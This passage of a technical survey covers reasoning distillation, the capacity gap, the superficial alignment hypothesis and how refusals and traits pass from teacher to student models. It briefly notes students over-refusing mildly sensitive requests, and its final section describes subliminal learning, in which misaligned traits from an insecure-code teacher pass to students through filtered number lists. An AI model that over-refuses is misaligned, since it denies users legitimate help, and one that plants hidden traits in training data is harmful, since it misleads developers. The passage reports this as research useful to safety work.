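If 4 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the other 12 earn 0, each successful attempt gets a value of +1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58. Training makes text with a positive value more probable and text with a negative value less probable. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the solutions grew longer and included more checking, more alternative approaches and more uses of the word "wait". Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so the developers built R1 by adding readable examples and further rounds of training.

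R1's student models received only supervised fine-tuning, on the 800,000 examples. The table gives the percentage scores that *DeepSeek-R1* reports. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

| Model | AIME 2024, one try | AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
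| Student, 7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | – | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but scored 16 points lower on GPQA Diamond, where guessing yields 25% and scientific knowledge matters more. Its single answers were also unreliable. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem nearly doubled its AIME score, so the right answer was often the most common one even on problems it got wrong on many tries.

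The developers also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of the 32-billion-parameter student, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that distillation worked better. They inferred that the larger model had learned reasoning patterns that the smaller one could not easily learn on its own.

These scores don't show how much each student gained, because the table compares the students with other models and not with their own starting points. The revised paper adds that the students outperform the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which were trained differently. DeepSeek lists Qwen2.5-Math, a family specialised in mathematics, as the starting point for the 1.5B and 7B students, so they had some of their mathematical ability before distillation.

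### Long traces and small students

Li and colleagues tested whether small students benefit from long reasoning traces. They fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models on solutions to problems from the 7,500-problem MATH training set. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote the long traces, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the short ones. A second comparison used short solutions from a large teacher (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and a small one (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct). In each comparison, the researchers kept only problems that both teachers had solved, so the two students trained on the same questions. Every student trained for two epochs.

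The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
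| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better when trained on short traces, while all five larger ones did better with long traces. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. Others call it the capacity gap, meaning that distillation works less well when the teacher is far more capable than the student.

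The evidence on teacher size is weaker. Only the three smallest students did worse with the large teacher. When the researchers repeated the comparison with Gemma and Llama teachers, no student of 3 billion parameters or fewer scored more than two points lower with the larger teacher.

The averages also give each test equal weight, although AIME has 30 problems and MATH has 5,000. For Qwen2.5-3B, long traces lowered the average by 3.1 points, and two AIME problems account for 1.3 of those points. But the model's MATH score also fell, from 61.0% to 56.2%, which is too large a drop on 5,000 problems to be chance.

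Part of the problem was the length of the answers. Qwen2.5-3B wrote 3,385 tokens per answer after training on long traces and 576 after training on short ones. In one published example, the student trained on long traces kept repeating itself and never finished. Li and colleagues suspect that a lack of subject knowledge also contributed, because a small model specialised in mathematics had a smaller gap than a general model of the same size.

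Mixing one long trace with every four short ones raised the average score by about two points over short traces alone, to 45.9 for Qwen2.5-3B and 35.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same ratio gave 45.8 and 34.7.

### Comparing each student with its earlier self

Li and colleagues compared students only after training. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeats the experiment on the six Qwen students with the same code and data, and adds each student's score before distillation. In most cases, training on the traces made the student worse at mathematics.

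Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 27.0 after training on long traces and 34.2 after training on short ones. If both scores are below its score before this training, both kinds of trace hurt the model, and the long ones hurt it more. Long traces are still worse for small students in this setting, but a developer would then do better not to train on either kind.

The comparison with ordinary training also casts doubt on mixing as a remedy. Li and colleagues' mixed runs used batches ten times as large as the ordinary runs, with the same number of epochs and the same learning rate, so they made a tenth as many updates, which limits the damage when training is harmful. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used the same large batches for ordinary training, it matched or beat the mixture of teachers on MATH-500. They ran this check on a 7-billion-parameter student and did not repeat it for the mixture of long and short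 traces, so that mixture may still help a 3-billion-parameter student.

To study cases in which distillation helps, Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 BBH tasks on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average, and trained students on about 150 questions per task. This time they kept every correct teacher solution, as a developer would. The next table shows average scores across the 15 tasks for students of the short-trace and long-trace teachers. The scores before distillation come from published results on the full tasks, while the scores after it cover only questions held back from training.

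| Student | Before distillation | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.3 | 46.9 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.9 | 67.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.0 | 75.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 83.1 | 82.6 |

Distillation brought large gains here, and trace length hardly mattered. The smallest student did slightly better with long traces and the largest with short ones, which is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics.

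Results varied more on individual tasks. Distillation helped consistently on 10 of the 15 tasks in this comparison and on 11 when the teachers differed in size (14 and 72 billion parameters). A capacity gap, in which the weaker teacher is better for the smallest students, appeared on 2 of those 10 tasks and 8 of those 11. Where one teacher was much more accurate, its students usually did better, but mainly because it supplied more correct solutions. On a task about closing brackets, the larger teacher solved 90 training questions and the smaller one solved 49. Their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average, but by only 3.3 when both groups trained on the 44 questions both teachers had solved.

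Each task had only about 100 test questions, and most results come from a single run. Three further runs on four of the tasks didn't change the conclusions about them. Kajitsuka and colleagues don't dispute that a capacity gap exists. They recommend first checking that distillation improves on the student's earlier score, then using the best teacher if it is much better than the others.

Their check also matters outside mathematics. On a counting task that fell just short of the 30-point threshold, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 82% before distillation and between 40% and 56% afterwards, depending on the teacher.

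Neither study contradicts DeepSeek's results, because the training differed so much. Li and colleagues' long-trace set had 5,383 examples, while DeepSeek's was about 150 times larger. Their students had also already been instruction-tuned, which gave them skills that further training could damage, while five of DeepSeek's six students started from models without instruction tuning. According to later work, Luo and others found that small students get much worse after training on a little long-trace data, and that only the larger ones recover fully with more data. A student trained on a few thousand traces may therefore be near its worst performance, a stage that DeepSeek's students had already trained past.

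### Removing the habit of reflection

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, looked for the effect of long traces in the student's weights. Their students were three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. To vary the amount of reflection in the training data, they blended the weights of a reasoning model, $\theta_R$, with those of a model that answers briefly, $\theta_I$:

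$$\theta_T(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_R + \lambda\,\theta_I$$

As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the teacher goes from writing long traces to answering briefly, and it stops reflecting fairly suddenly along the way. The researchers built three such series of teachers. For each series, they used only the MATH problems that every version had solved, which left between 1,015 and 2,261 problems per series.

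They trained the students with rank-16 adapters, so each change to a weight matrix, $\Delta W$, has 16 directions. Adapters trained on reflective teachers had between five and eight of these directions in common. If the columns of $V$ are the shared directions, subtracting the part of the change that lies along them gives

$$\Delta W' = (I - VV^\top)\,\Delta W$$

The table shows the effect on the first 200 problems of MATH-500, averaged over the nine pairings of teacher series and student. Reflective markers are words such as "wait" and "recheck".

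| Student | Markers per 1,000 words | Tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9% |
| Trained on short answers | 1.6 | 1,218 | 24.3% |
| Trained on long traces | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9% |
| Long traces, shared directions removed | 0.6 | 1,075 | 24.7% |
| Long traces, answers cut to the same length | 15.0 | 1,076 | 16.0% |

Training on long traces gave the student models the teacher's reflective manner but halved their accuracy. Removing the shared directions eliminated that manner and restored most of the accuracy. Cutting the answers short helped much less, presumably because it left them unfinished, while the students with the directions removed wrote short, complete answers. The students trained on short answers also ended slightly less accurate than they had started, which agrees with Kajitsuka and colleagues.

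The reverse operation was less successful. When the researchers added the shared directions at double strength to a student trained on short answers, the reflective words appeared early in its replies, but the share of answers it completed fell from 83–95%, depending on the teacher series, to 13.5% or less.

The study does not establish that reflection has a separate place in the weights. In five of the nine pairings, removing the strongest directions of the update worked about as well as removing the shared ones, and in some, removing random directions from the update came close. With two of the three teacher series, removal also returned the student almost to its untrained accuracy, so it may have undone most of the training. The researchers could separate reflection from solution length in only one series. They located the habit of writing long, reflective text in students whose accuracy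 had not improved with training.

### Overconfident guesses and abandoned answers

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, examined how distilled students go wrong, using teachers that they had deliberately made easier or harder to learn from. They trained each teacher further by reinforcement learning, with an objective that can be written as

$$R_{\text{task}} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned}\,\|\,\text{original}) + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned}\,\|\,\text{small model})$$

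The first two terms keep the teacher accurate and close to its original behaviour. With $\eta = -1$, the third term pulls its predictions towards those of a small model, and with $\eta = 1$ it pushes them away. The students then learned by on-policy distillation. These are the results on one set of mathematics problems, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student:

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
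|---|---|---|
| None (student before distillation) | – | 52.6% |
| Original, with reverse KL | 62.5% | 50.2% |
| Tuned towards the small model | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| Tuned away from the small model | 65.1% | 21.5% |

Two teachers of almost equal accuracy produced students 40 points apart, so a teacher's test score is a poor predictor of its students' accuracy. Distillation from the unmodified teacher slightly lowered one student's accuracy, and supervised fine-tuning lowered it further, to 46.0%. On the same problems, supervised fine-tuning raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy from 41.3% to 48.5%, so the effect of distillation depends on the student even when the tests are the same.

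Zhan and colleagues then read answers from the students of the hard-to-learn teachers, choosing questions that the same students had usually answered correctly before. One of the three recurring failures they found was fluent, confident guessing on factual questions. They suggest that reinforcement learning had rewarded the teachers for guessing and that distillation passed the habit on, much as Schulman and Goldberg had predicted for other reasons.

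On reasoning questions, the students often reached a correct intermediate answer, began an unnecessary check with words such as "Wait, let me verify", and changed to a wrong answer. When the researchers gave the teacher the same text up to that point, it kept the correct answer 89% to 95% of the time. The third failure was repetition, from which the students rarely recovered.

These failures come from teachers built to cause them, so their frequency is weak evidence of how often ordinary distillation fails. But ordinary teachers can also mislead. On more than a third of the mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B's probabilities favoured a wrong solution by the student over a correct one.

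### Right answers and the teacher's method

A student follows its teacher's method if the written steps serve the same function in both models' reasoning. For example, a step that checks a result should catch mistakes and leave correct results unchanged. Test scores alone can't show whether a student does this. Li, Kajitsuka, Kim and their colleagues all selected training traces by the final answer, and none graded the students' steps.

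For each token that a trained student wrote, Li and colleagues checked how highly the untrained student would have ranked it. The biggest shifts were in words such as "wait", "But" and "Let", which they describe as matters of speaking style. These shifts could still matter, because "wait" can introduce a real correction, and its use rose along with accuracy in R1-Zero. In two other studies, however, students copied the form of checking but did not benefit from it. Kim and colleagues' students used the same words in answers that never ended, and accuracy improved when the researchers removed those words. Zhan and colleagues' students began a check as their teacher might but did not carry it through as the teacher would.

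The best evidence that a student can learn a method comes from tasks with a fixed procedure. In one BBH task, seven people repeatedly swap objects, and the model has to say what one of them holds at the end. Guessing would score 14%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 16% before distillation. After training on solutions to 15 BBH tasks, including 132 for this one, it scored 94%, compared with 86% for the 14-billion-parameter teacher that wrote them. A change of tone could not produce that gain, so the student probably learned to track the swaps in writing, much as Tang and Yang's students learned to work through branching calculations. However, nobody altered the written steps to see whether the answer changed.

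DeepSeek's distilled models are harder to judge. AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, so style and lucky guesses cannot explain a score of 55.5%. But the published scores do not show whether the models learned methods from R1 or became better at using mathematics that their base models had already learned.

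## How deeply fine-tuning changes a model

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, their word for the training that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a text in the style of an exam, a forum thread or an encyclopedia, and on this view fine-tuning mostly determines which style it uses. If the hypothesis is right, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model.

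### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from existing language tasks, so there was no teacher model. They trained for 15 epochs and picked the best checkpoint by hand, because the answers kept improving even as the loss on held-out text rose.

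Crowd workers then compared the model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003, the model that generated Alpaca's training data. They preferred LIMA to a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca trained on 52 times as many examples.

In further experiments with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the answers. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in multi-turn chats from 45% to 76%. Zhou and colleagues argue that so few examples could not have taught the model to converse, so it must have learned this in pretraining.

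All of these results are based on answer ratings, which are poor at detecting factual errors. In one published conversation, LIMA correctly mentioned Neil Armstrong's first step on the Moon. A few turns later, in an imagined account of the landing, it had Buzz Aldrin step out first.

### Comparing two models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called a token unshifted if the base model ranked it first, marginal if it came second or third, and shifted if it came lower.

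Suppose a tuned model answers the earlier question about Tanzania with "Sure! The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma." The ranks below are made up, and each word again counts as one token.

| Tuned model's token | Base model's first choice | Rank under the base model | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | What | 40 | shifted |
| ! | , | 2 | marginal |
| The | The | 1 | unshifted |
| capital | capital | 1 | unshifted |
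| of | of | 1 | unshifted |
| Tanzania | Tanzania | 1 | unshifted |
| is | is | 1 | unshifted |
| Dodoma | Dar | 2 | marginal |
| . | . | 1 | unshifted |
| (end marker) | What | 5 | shifted |

Six of the ten tokens are unshifted, two are marginal and two are shifted. The base model would have started with another exam question ("What…"). After the tuned model's "Sure!", the base model's predictions match most of the tokens that follow.

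For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, Lin and colleagues found that 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. They put the shifted share at 5% to 7% for three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, one of them Llama-2 and a later Vicuna. The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or structure, such as "Hello", "However", "Here" and "Remember", or words used in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". In an answer about dogs, the breed's name and size were mostly unshifted. The base and tuned models differed most at the start of an answer and agreed more as it went on.

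If tuning changes so little, a good prompt might replace it. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which describes a helpful assistant and gives three sample answers in ChatGPT's style. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the resulting responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and the table shows the averages.

| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL prompt | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
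| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.46 (Vicuna), 4.47 (Llama-2-Chat) |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the URIAL prompt, the two stronger base models scored higher than their fine-tuned versions. Llama-2-7B's rating for factual accuracy rose from 3.14 to 4.16, although its weights had not changed and the prompt's three sample answers contain few facts that would help answer other questions. The prompt may have helped the model use facts it had already learned, or GPT-4 may have given higher ratings for the presentation. Lin and colleagues found that the prompted models remained weak at coding and mathematics, and accept that those skills may still need fine-tuning.

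### A few tokens can change the result

Changing a small share of tokens can still have a large effect. In the example, "Dodoma" is one token in ten, but whether the answer is right depends on it.

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) swapped tokens between Qwen2.5-32B and versions of it that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. The base model wrote the solution, but the trained model chose the token wherever their predictions differed by more than a set threshold. On AIME 2024, about 38 substitutions per answer, fewer than 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. In the reverse experiment, the base model chose about 29 tokens in each of the trained model's answers, and accuracy fell back to 8%. With a more heavily trained version, it took about 280 substitutions to raise the base model's accuracy from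 8% to 44%.

Most of the base model's substitutions looked reasonable to a human reader but led to wrong solutions. Where the two models clearly differed, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Much of this training would therefore count as marginal under Lin and colleagues' categories, although it let the model solve three to five times as many problems.

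### Skills that improve with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, replaced ratings with tests that have right answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 or so examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following, or questions that require combining two facts. Scores kept rising as they added examples, roughly as a power law:

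$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the score in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, $a$ is 19.5 and $b$ is 7.66, so the curve gives 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after the full 7,500. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by $10^{1/7.66} \approx 1.35$. For coding, where $b$ is 23.4, the same increase multiplies the score by only 1.10. The curve can only describe the tested range, since it would pass 100% on GSM8K at about 280,000 examples.

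They also used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling. A model trained on 100 worked solutions may therefore appear fully trained when it still has a lot to gain from further training.

Ratings can favor a model that is worse at solving math problems. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K solutions. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o was asked which answers were better, it chose the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24% of the time.

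These results show that a few examples are not enough to bring a model to its best performance on every task. They refute Zhou and colleagues only if greater reliability on problems the base model could already sometimes solve counts as a new capability.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge, using 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining. To answer a question about the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, the model had to learn from the new data that the artist was Miley Cyrus, then recall her father from pretraining. Fine-tuning on the events raised the base model's accuracy on such questions from 12% to 37%. The accuracy of a copy first trained on two-step questions rose from 27% to 55%.

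The researchers conclude that this practice helps a model absorb new facts. But both copies gained nearly the same amount from learning the events, 25 and 28 points, so the practised copy's lead came mostly from its higher starting score. Practice helped more clearly when the event was in the prompt, where the practised copy gained 44 points and the other gained 22. With or without practice, fine-tuning taught the models some facts, which is compatible with the "almost" in the original hypothesis.

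### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of the improvement is superficial. A language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$, and its last layer, a matrix $W$, converts these into a score for every possible next token. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from a change to $W$ alone:

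$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

The weight change $\Delta W$ was trained to match the predictions of Llama-2-Chat, with forward KL divergence as the loss and everything else in the Llama-2 base models frozen. The altered model can favour different words, but it processes the text exactly as before.

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7% | 34% |
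| With a new output layer | 14.0% | 66% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6% | 23% |
| With a new output layer | 22.6% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 32.4% | 71% |

On average, the new output layer recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in arithmetic and nearly 80% of its gain on TruthfulQA. It recovered all of the gain on tests for harmful and toxic replies.

One of the arithmetic problems asks for the total cost of pastries, with subtotals of $204, $160 and $330. The base model ignored the quantities and answered $203. With the new output layer, it laid out the calculation as the chat model did and got all three subtotals right, but added them up to $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining error to a lack of deeper processing, which a new output layer cannot supply.

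The boundary between superficial and deep changes is somewhat arbitrary. The output layer of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights, so a change to that layer alone can still be large. A brief prompt affects every layer, yet Lin and colleagues treat its success as evidence that tuning is superficial.

### Measuring the change in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put these approaches on a single scale. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task when it can use the base model for free:

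$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\,\{\,\text{length}(P) : \text{score of } P \text{ on } T \text{ with access to } \theta \ge \delta\,\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $P$ is the program. The program might contain a prompt, a set of training examples or the weights of an adapter, all of which count toward its length in bits. In this version, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

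The researchers use the model to compress prompts and training examples. A token with probability $p$ under the model takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so text the model predicts well takes few bits. In the earlier example, the reply "The capital is Dodoma." had a total loss of 5.55 before training, or $5.55 / \ln 2 \approx 8$ bits.

A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on GSM8K. No pretrained model in the study scored above 29.6% without one. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and longer ones brought no substantial improvement. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, training examples among those of middle length, and adapters among the longest.

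This helps reconcile the earlier findings. The first few examples can bring a large gain, as Zhou and colleagues found, while each further gain takes more examples, as Raghavendra and colleagues found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object to Chen and colleagues' definition, because retraining the output layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate.

But the reformulation mostly restates the dispute. The researchers decline to say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for the change to count as superficial, so no result could clearly refute the hypothesis. The program lengths they report are only upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist, and they could not estimate how long a program would have to be without the pretrained model. Some of their results also suggest that later training adds something. With every method they tried, the base version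 of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, scored at most 58.4% on GSM8K, while the fully trained version scored 82.8%, though its training had included GSM8K problems.

A short program may also contain new facts. The five tables that Tang and Yang's students failed to learn contain 500 random digits, which take $500 \times \log_2 10 \approx 1{,}660$ bits, well under the 4,358 bits of the program above. A large number of unrelated facts requires a long program, because one fact does not help to compress another. At 20 bits each, a million missing facts would take 2.5 megabytes.

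### Students of stronger models

Most of these studies did not use a stronger teacher. People wrote LIMA's examples, and Chen and colleagues' teacher was a tuned version of the same base model. Vicuna is an exception, and its low share of shifted tokens suggests that a student can acquire ChatGPT's manner through fairly light changes. The Vicuna variant trained on only 3,000 conversations also suggests this.

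Training on a reasoning model's traces seems to change a student more. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This changed the model's predictions at many more positions than reinforcement learning did, and the changes occurred throughout the answer. The fine-tuned model also chose tokens outside the base model's top three more often. The researchers ran their swapping experiment only on models trained with reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how many of the student's changes affected its accuracy.

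*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast for models that were already assistants. Fine-tuning on worked solutions shifted 5.5% of tokens and left 78.9% unshifted, while reinforcement learning shifted 0.2% and left 95.1% unshifted.

Larger changes to the student model do not necessarily mean that it has learned more. Huan, Li and colleagues (*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, 2025) trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on correct mathematics solutions by a larger Qwen model, and another with reinforcement learning on the same problems.

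| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Following instructions (IFEval) | Spotting made-up claims (HaluEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.0% | 42.6% | 69.2% | 35.7% |
| Trained on the teacher's traces | 52.0% | 55.9% | 42.3% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.7% | 57.7% | 70.0% | 40.7% |

The student's predictions had moved much further from the base model's, but the student did no better at mathematics than the other copy and became considerably worse at other tasks. It scored 2.3% at spotting made-up claims, probably because it often failed to answer in the expected form.

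None of these methods can show which facts a student has learned. In the Tanzania example, a tuned model that answered "Dar es Salaam" would have more unshifted tokens than one that answered correctly, because the base model already gave the wrong city a higher probability. The comparison also covers only the text the tuned model generated, so it misses facts that don't appear there.

Answer format can also distort the comparison. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) notes that pretrained models often favour words such as "the" at the start of an answer, while a tuned model goes straight to the relevant word. This difference may reflect phrasing rather than knowledge, so the paper compares the two models only on the ten tokens that the tuned model ranks highest.

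Researchers have to test a fact before and after training to find out whether a student has gained or lost it, as Gekhman and colleagues did. In an apparent loss described by Lin and colleagues, Mistral 7B with the URIAL prompt correctly named Meta when asked whether Facebook had changed its name, but the fine-tuned version said the name had not changed. In a count of shifted tokens, that error might appear only as a shift to the word "No".

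## Tests of whether refusals, tone and hidden traits pass to the student

In Lin and colleagues' token comparisons, fine-tuning mostly changed words that set the tone or belong to refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". A student is therefore likely to learn refusals more easily than facts. Refusals are also worded similarly whatever the request, so training on one helps the student learn the others.

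### Toxicity and refusals

Gudibande and colleagues tested their students on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings from the web that can lead a model to continue with insults or threats. An automatic classifier scored the continuations. The students wrote less toxic text than their base models, and more imitation data reduced toxicity further, because the students learned to abstain much as ChatGPT does. The researchers conclude that imitation works well for developers who have a strong base model and want to avoid the cost of annotating fine-tuning data.

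Wang, Ivison and colleagues used ToxiGen, which prompts a model to produce hateful statements about various groups, to compare training datasets. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs from LLaMA models trained on some of these datasets.

| Training data | Source of the answers | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base LLaMA) | – | 85.4 | 82.6 |
| Dolly | people | 72.1 | 78.9 |
| Open Assistant | people | 39.2 | 5.2 |
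| Code-Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 84.3 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 63.2 | 58.1 |
| Alpaca's instructions, new answers | GPT-4 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 77.2 | 41.2 |
| ShareGPT | mostly ChatGPT | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The two Alpaca rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same instructions and differ only in the teacher. With GPT-4's answers, the larger student's rate of toxic output fell from 58.1% to 1.2%. A cautious teacher doesn't guarantee a low rate, however. The student trained on Baize, whose answers also came from ChatGPT, still produced toxic text 41.2% of the time, perhaps because the dataset contains few refusals. A teacher model isn't necessary either, since training on the human-written Open Assistant data reduced the larger model's rate to 5.2%.

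ChatGPT produced toxic text in 27.7% of cases and GPT-4 in 10.6%, both more often than the students trained on ShareGPT to imitate them. Wang, Ivison and colleagues suspect that the students overfitted to refusals and decline anything even moderately toxic, whereas the GPT models balance refusing against being helpful.

Both tests use prompts unlike most ShareGPT conversations, so the habit of refusing extends to unfamiliar requests that look offensive. But a student that refuses harmless questions about a sensitive subject would still get a good toxicity score, and neither test is designed to check whether a student complies when a user disguises a harmful request. Chen and colleagues reproduced a chat model's gains on such tests by retraining only the output layer, so refusal may need only a shallow change to the model, which would make the behaviour easy to learn and perhaps also easy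 to lose.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A reader can see the refusals in ShareGPT. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, describe what they call subliminal learning, in which the student learns something that the training text shows no sign of.

Their main experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. The researchers gave the teacher the system message "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." and had it continue 30,000 short lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers in the required format, and kept 10,000 of the rest. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these for 10 epochs, without the system message, and asked it in 50 ways to name its favourite animal. It named the owl more than 60% of the time,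 up from 12% before training.

The researchers repeated this with other animals and trees, ten in all, and each student shifted towards its teacher's preference. Students did not shift this way when their teacher had no stated preference or preferred a different animal or tree. Putting the number lists in the model's prompt, instead of training on them, also had no effect. Training on short programs worked as well as training on numbers, even after GPT-4.1 had removed any programs that hinted at the animal.

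More serious traits can pass in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make models express harmful views on unrelated subjects. This teacher then wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the lists gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time. The original GPT-4.1 gave none, and students of two teachers without this trait did so less than 1% of the time.

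In a version closer to ordinary distillation, the insecure-code teacher wrote solutions to GSM8K problems. The researchers removed 56% of the solutions, keeping only those that had the right answer and that GPT-4.1 judged harmless. The student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers about 8% of the time. Several of the reasoning studies described earlier also selected traces by their final answers, which would not have stopped a trait like this from passing to the student.

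The effect extends to skills as well as attitudes. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as teacher and student. The teacher was trained to count letters and then answered Alpaca's ordinary instructions. A student trained on those answers became better at counting letters, while a control student stayed at the base model's accuracy of 26.6%.

### Why the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues also trained students on numbers generated by a different model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, and an OpenAI developer has reportedly said that the two share starting weights. The other pairs, including GPT-4.1 nano with Qwen2.5-7B, showed no reliable transfer. This suggests that the numbers contained no general reference to owls, since any capable student should have picked one up.

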